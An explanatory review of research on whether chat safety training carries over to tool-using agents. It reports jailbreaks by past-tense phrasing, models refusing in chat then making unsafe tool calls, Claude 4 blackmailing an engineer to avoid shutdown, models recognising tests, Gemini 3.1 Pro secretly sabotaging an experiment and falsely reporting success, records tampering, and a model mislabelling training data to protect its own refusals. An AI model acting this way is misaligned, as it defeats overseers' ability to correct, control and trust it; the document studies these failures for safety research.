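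Harmful requests written in the future tense succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 5% of the time, compared with 53% for the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety data may contain more requests about the future or hypothetical events, or that models may regard questions about history as more innocent. Counting tenses in the safety data would have predicted the difference if the first explanation is right, but could have missed it if the second is, because both tenses might have been equally rare. Researchers could test this with Olmo 3, whose training data is public, by counting the tenses and then testing the model on both.

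To test the measures fairly, researchers would need to choose a list of properties before they know where the model fails. They would compute each measure for every property, test the trained model on all of them, and publish the cases where refusals transferred as well as the failures. The list should include properties that no one expects to matter, because researchers would once have put the past tense in that group. It should also include gaps that are already easy to see, such as the lack of agent tasks in most safety datasets.

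## Whether chat-based safety training transfers to agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending emails, editing files or placing trades. A developer can easily check a safety dataset for agent tasks by counting the examples that contain tool calls, but a count close to zero doesn't show how the trained model will behave once it has tools. In some cases, models refused a request in chat but carried it out when they had tools. In others, training on chat data improved behaviour in agent tasks more than training on data that closely resembled those tasks.

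### Refusing in chat and acting anyway

In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues tested whether refusals in chat carry over to tool use. They wrote each harmful request as a plain chat message, as a request that names tools the model can use, and as a request that adds pressure or a jailbreak. The topics were finance, healthcare, education and law. A program then checked every tool call against 20 rules, such as one against retrieving protected patient data. Their main measure is

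$$\text{divergence} = \Pr(\text{unsafe tool call} \mid \text{the model refused the request in chat})$$

The table shows the results without added pressure. The last two columns compare a neutral system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) with one containing safety reminders.

| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence, all system prompts | Neutral prompt | Safety reminders |
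|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, yet Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high, so a model's refusal rate in chat is a poor predictor of how it behaves with tools. Command R's low divergence is partly misleading, because the model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

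These are open models, several from 2024. The versions with tools are also worded differently from the chat versions, so the tools may not account for the whole gap.

The mechanism resembles the one in low-resource languages. In four of the five models, activations along a refusal direction were weaker when tools were available, and weaker activations predicted unsafe tool calls with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. Restoring the activations to their chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. But it did so mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

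*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes cases where a model wrote a refusal and made the prohibited tool call anyway. Graders that read only text can miss such failures.

The obvious remedy is to train on agent tasks. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) surveys several methods for doing this, including AgentAlign, which combines refusals of harmful agent tasks with worked examples of harmless ones. Anthropic tried a similar remedy for a different kind of agent failure, and it had surprisingly little effect at first.

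### Why Claude 4 misbehaved

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's email reads that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, threatened to reveal the affair. Nobody had asked for anything harmful, so a habit of refusing harmful requests would not have prevented these threats.

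Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

1. The safety training accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
2. Other training, meant to make the model more capable, generalized badly.
3. The safety training had gaps, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data was chat without tools, while pretraining includes a lot of science fiction about AIs that behave badly. The model may therefore have treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go.

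Several findings fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the character it had learned to play. The researchers also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, none of which targeted the test scenarios, and misbehaviour fell significantly even though the later fine-tuning was unchanged. Models also kept improving during reinforcement learning, including one that had received no special data.

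The runs behind the last finding used only environments meant to teach harmlessness, so they can't rule out that training for other abilities caused the failure. The stories' success doesn't prove that pretraining caused it either, since a remedy can work without reversing the cause. The fallback hypothesis is still the most plausible of the three, but the evidence for it is indirect.

If the hypothesis is right, it helps with the hardest part of the forecast, the failure rate on uncovered traffic. A developer could estimate that rate by testing the model before the new training. Let $u$ be the uncovered share of traffic, $r_c$ the failure rate on covered traffic after training, and $r_0$ the failure rate on uncovered traffic before training. Then

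$$R = (1-u)\,r_c + u\,(1-t)\,r_0$$

where $t$ is the share of the uncovered failures that training removes anyway. A complete fallback means $t = 0$. The difficulty is that $t$ varies enormously, even between datasets that look alike.

### Near-copies of the test and advice to users

Kutasov and colleagues first generated tens of thousands of scenarios like those in the tests, in which an AI with a strong goal sees an unethical way to achieve it. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to a language-model judge, the AI had avoided the unethical option.

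In a second version, they gave the model instructions to follow while writing its answers, such as to be open about its uncertainty and work within established rules, then removed those instructions before training. The AI avoided the unethical option in both versions, but in the second it more often explained its values and reasons.

Their best dataset contained no such scenarios. Instead, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be able to do without human approval. The table shows average misbehaviour on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

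| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice matched a set of near-copies 28 times its size, and the model trained on the advice also did better on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on near-copies.

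Most of the measures in earlier sections would probably have ranked these datasets in the wrong order. The near-copies are closer in distribution to the tests than the advice is, and they cover agent scenarios that the advice leaves out. A developer who counted tool calls in Claude 4's safety data would have found the gap, but might then have filled it with the less effective data.

The quality of the answers mattered as much as the kind of prompt. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, and rewrote the answer to fit better. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%, and $t$ was 14% instead of about 95%. Any score computed only from the prompts would be the same for both versions of the data.

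A score computed from the answers might differ between the two datasets, but only if it measures the right quality. The judge that checked whether the AI had avoided the unethical option accepted both the near-copies that led to the 15% and those that led to the 3%. Filtering with Anthropic's RLHF preference model worked even worse than filtering with this judge.

Kutasov and colleagues also varied the format of the chat environments in reinforcement learning. They kept the users' harmful requests but added tool definitions and more complex system prompts. No task needed the tools, yet scores on the agent tests improved somewhat faster during training. A developer who counted the formats in the training data would have predicted the direction of this effect correctly. The researchers made both changes together, so the tool definitions may not account for all of the effect.

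A team at Google DeepMind tried similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash. After training on single-turn advice, the model showed mild to significant improvements on all four of the team's safety tests, two of which involved tools. Because the advice data contained no tool calls, some early models became worse at using tools. This could look like good behaviour, since a model that can't use a tool may invent a reason for not using it. Mixing in ordinary training data reduced these problems.

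### Transfer from a small share of the training mix

In June 2026 OpenAI published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, the study that Samyani and Jozdien later replicated. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues generated realistic conversations that call for 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 domains. These conversations made up 5% of one model's training mix. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the standard mix alone.

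The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests built independently of the training data, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three regressions. In another run, the 5% consisted entirely of health conversations. That model did better on 17 of 19 tests, with one significant regression. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, although none of the added data involved code.

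The rewards caused the improvement, not the conversations alone. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations with different rewards, seven of ten representative tests improved significantly with rewards for the traits, and none did with rewards for general helpfulness.

Part of the gain came from refusing more. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. When the researchers compared scores only where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.11 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 tests measured the trained traits directly, and the average gain on the other 13 was only about 0.06. On a test for scheming, the gain was 0.002, so nearly all of the improvement there may have come from refusals.

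The results for tool use were also mixed. On a test of deceptive tool use, which the training didn't target, the misbehaviour rate fell from 91.3% to 67.8%, so the training transferred from chat to agents, but the model still misbehaved in most cases. Samyani and Jozdien's uneven results across three models suggest that the starting model matters too.

### Identical data, different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed this directly. Its method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model reads synthetic documents about a specification of how it should behave and why.

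The simplest experiment used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. One was first trained on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, to a liking for affordable things. The other was trained on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same statements of these cheese preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

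This is a working version of the "saferous" puzzle. The cheese data fits both values equally well, and the model's earlier training determines which one it learns.

It follows that no measure of the candidate data alone can be sufficient. Let $g(D, Q)$ be any forecast computed from the data and the traffic, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the failure rates of two models after training on $D$. The forecast is the same for both, so

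$$|g - R_1| + |g - R_2| \ge |R_1 - R_2|$$

If two models get the same forecast, it must be wrong for at least one of them by at least half the difference between their actual failure rates. For example, if one model ends up failing 40% of the time and the other 10%, the forecast is off by at least 15 percentage points for one of them, however good the measure is.

A developer with one starting model only needs to rank drafts of the training data for that model, and a data-only measure might still do that. A measure that included the midtraining documents could also distinguish the two Llama models. But a model's full training history is enormous, and outsiders usually can't see it, so testing the model is more practical than measuring all of it.

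Li and colleagues found large differences in a more realistic case too. They trained two models on single-turn conversations about self-preservation and related subjects, then tested them as email agents that discover they may be replaced. These are the misbehaviour rates:

| Model | Before | Chat data with written-out reasoning | Midtraining and chat data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
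| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The chat data that included reasoning reduced misbehaviour by about 29% in Qwen2.5 and 74% in Qwen3, so $t$ depends heavily on the model even without midtraining. Midtraining also cut the chat data needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. With enough chat data that included reasoning, however, Qwen3 did about as well without midtraining as with it. A forecaster who tested only small datasets would have overestimated how much midtraining helps with larger ones.

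These experiments also support the idea that explaining the reasons for rules helps. Li and colleagues started with a specification of five rules, then either explained the values behind them or added more detailed rules. Both changes reduced misbehaviour, but explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, the frequency of this error fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with more rules.

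### Datasets found by trial

None of these groups forecast which dataset would do best. Kutasov and colleagues describe trying many variants as one of the most important parts of their work, and they used fine-tuning in most experiments because it was quick to repeat. The advice data was the best of the datasets they developed that did not resemble the test. When the best of many candidates is chosen by test score, that score tends to overstate how good it is, because some of its lead is luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect, however, because the advice data did better on the broader assessment.

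The Google DeepMind team made one prediction from the data, and it failed. Many of their training answers opened by validating the user's feelings, and the team suspected that this taught the model to go along with users' delusions. When they removed those answers and retrained, the share of the model's replies with such openings fell from 26% to 20%, but its score on the delusion test was about the same.

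Style can matter a great deal, though. In an early experiment, the same team wrote examples in which the model asks the user to clarify unclear requests. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". A developer could have seen this risk before training by counting how many answers contained a clarifying question.

Another concern is that the developers mostly designed, ran and graded their own tests. OpenAI's 53 tests included public ones by outside researchers, which helps, and the Google DeepMind results show that Anthropic's approach isn't limited to Claude. But success on a few tests is weak evidence of success on others. Across 13 OpenAI models, Jagadeesh and colleagues found that the average rank correlation between pairs of alignment tests was only 0.107. A dataset chosen because it reduces blackmail might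 therefore do little to reduce other failures.

### Models that recognise the test

Test recognition can make transfer look better than it is. Suppose that a model recognises a share $a$ of tests and always behaves well in those, and misbehaves at a rate $m$ in the rest. The measured rate is then

$$(1-a)\,m$$

Training can lower this number by reducing $m$ or by raising $a$, but only reducing $m$ makes the model safer. If $m$ stays at 20% while $a$ rises from 25% to 90%, measured misbehaviour falls from 15% to 2%, which would look like excellent transfer.

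Training on near-copies seems particularly likely to have this effect because it shows the model what tests look like. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies. According to Fortune (2025), Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic declined to publish Haiku 4.5's full results for the blackmail tests and two similar ones because the model recognised them so often, according to a passage from the system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

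Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model's internal features for concepts such as fake or suspicious content grew stronger during training. When researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned tests less and, in some cases, misbehaved more. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites a later result from the research behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), in which suppressing Sonnet 4.5's representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

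So the 0% was too low, but 7% isn't necessarily the true rate either. The suppression may have been incomplete, which would make 7% too low as well, or it may have disturbed the model in other ways, as adding vectors to activations sometimes does.

Avoiding near-copies doesn't solve the problem. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion of being tested significantly more than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic said the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

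Prompts from real traffic are harder to recognise as tests, as deployment simulation showed for ordinary chat. Sixteen of OpenAI's 53 tests used such prompts, and the model trained on beneficial traits did better on 14 of them. But its average gain was 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37 tests. Some of that difference could come from the model recognising tests, and some from the two groups of tests measuring different failures.

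### What agent tests found in summer 2026

By mid-2026 Anthropic had greatly reduced misbehaviour in the original blackmail scenarios. Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures by inventing workplace simulations and running them on models from six companies. They ran each model 20 times per scenario and used a language model to judge the runs.

In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and then reported success. Of the 11 other models tested, only Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention, and only once, but most sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team afterwards.

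In another, the founder of a failing startup asks the model to help hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none of its 20 runs, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank models. They searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they didn't find a version of the scenario that would make that model fail. The results do show that good behaviour in the older tests did not carry over to every agent task.

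One failure seems to come from the models' ethical values. The researchers asked models to label transcripts in which Claude had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, for example by declining to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that transcripts with this label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When told that the "compliant" label would have that effect instead, it gave the wrong label 3.3% of the time. Error rates for other companies' models changed much less, but the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to care about.

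Stricter labelling instructions reduced the Claude models' error rates to between 6.7% and 23.3%. Several models then often declined to give a label, which is easier to detect than a wrong label. Developers use models like these to filter and label safety data, so a judge that mislabels data to protect a behaviour could change what the next model learns. A forecast based on those labels would include the same errors.
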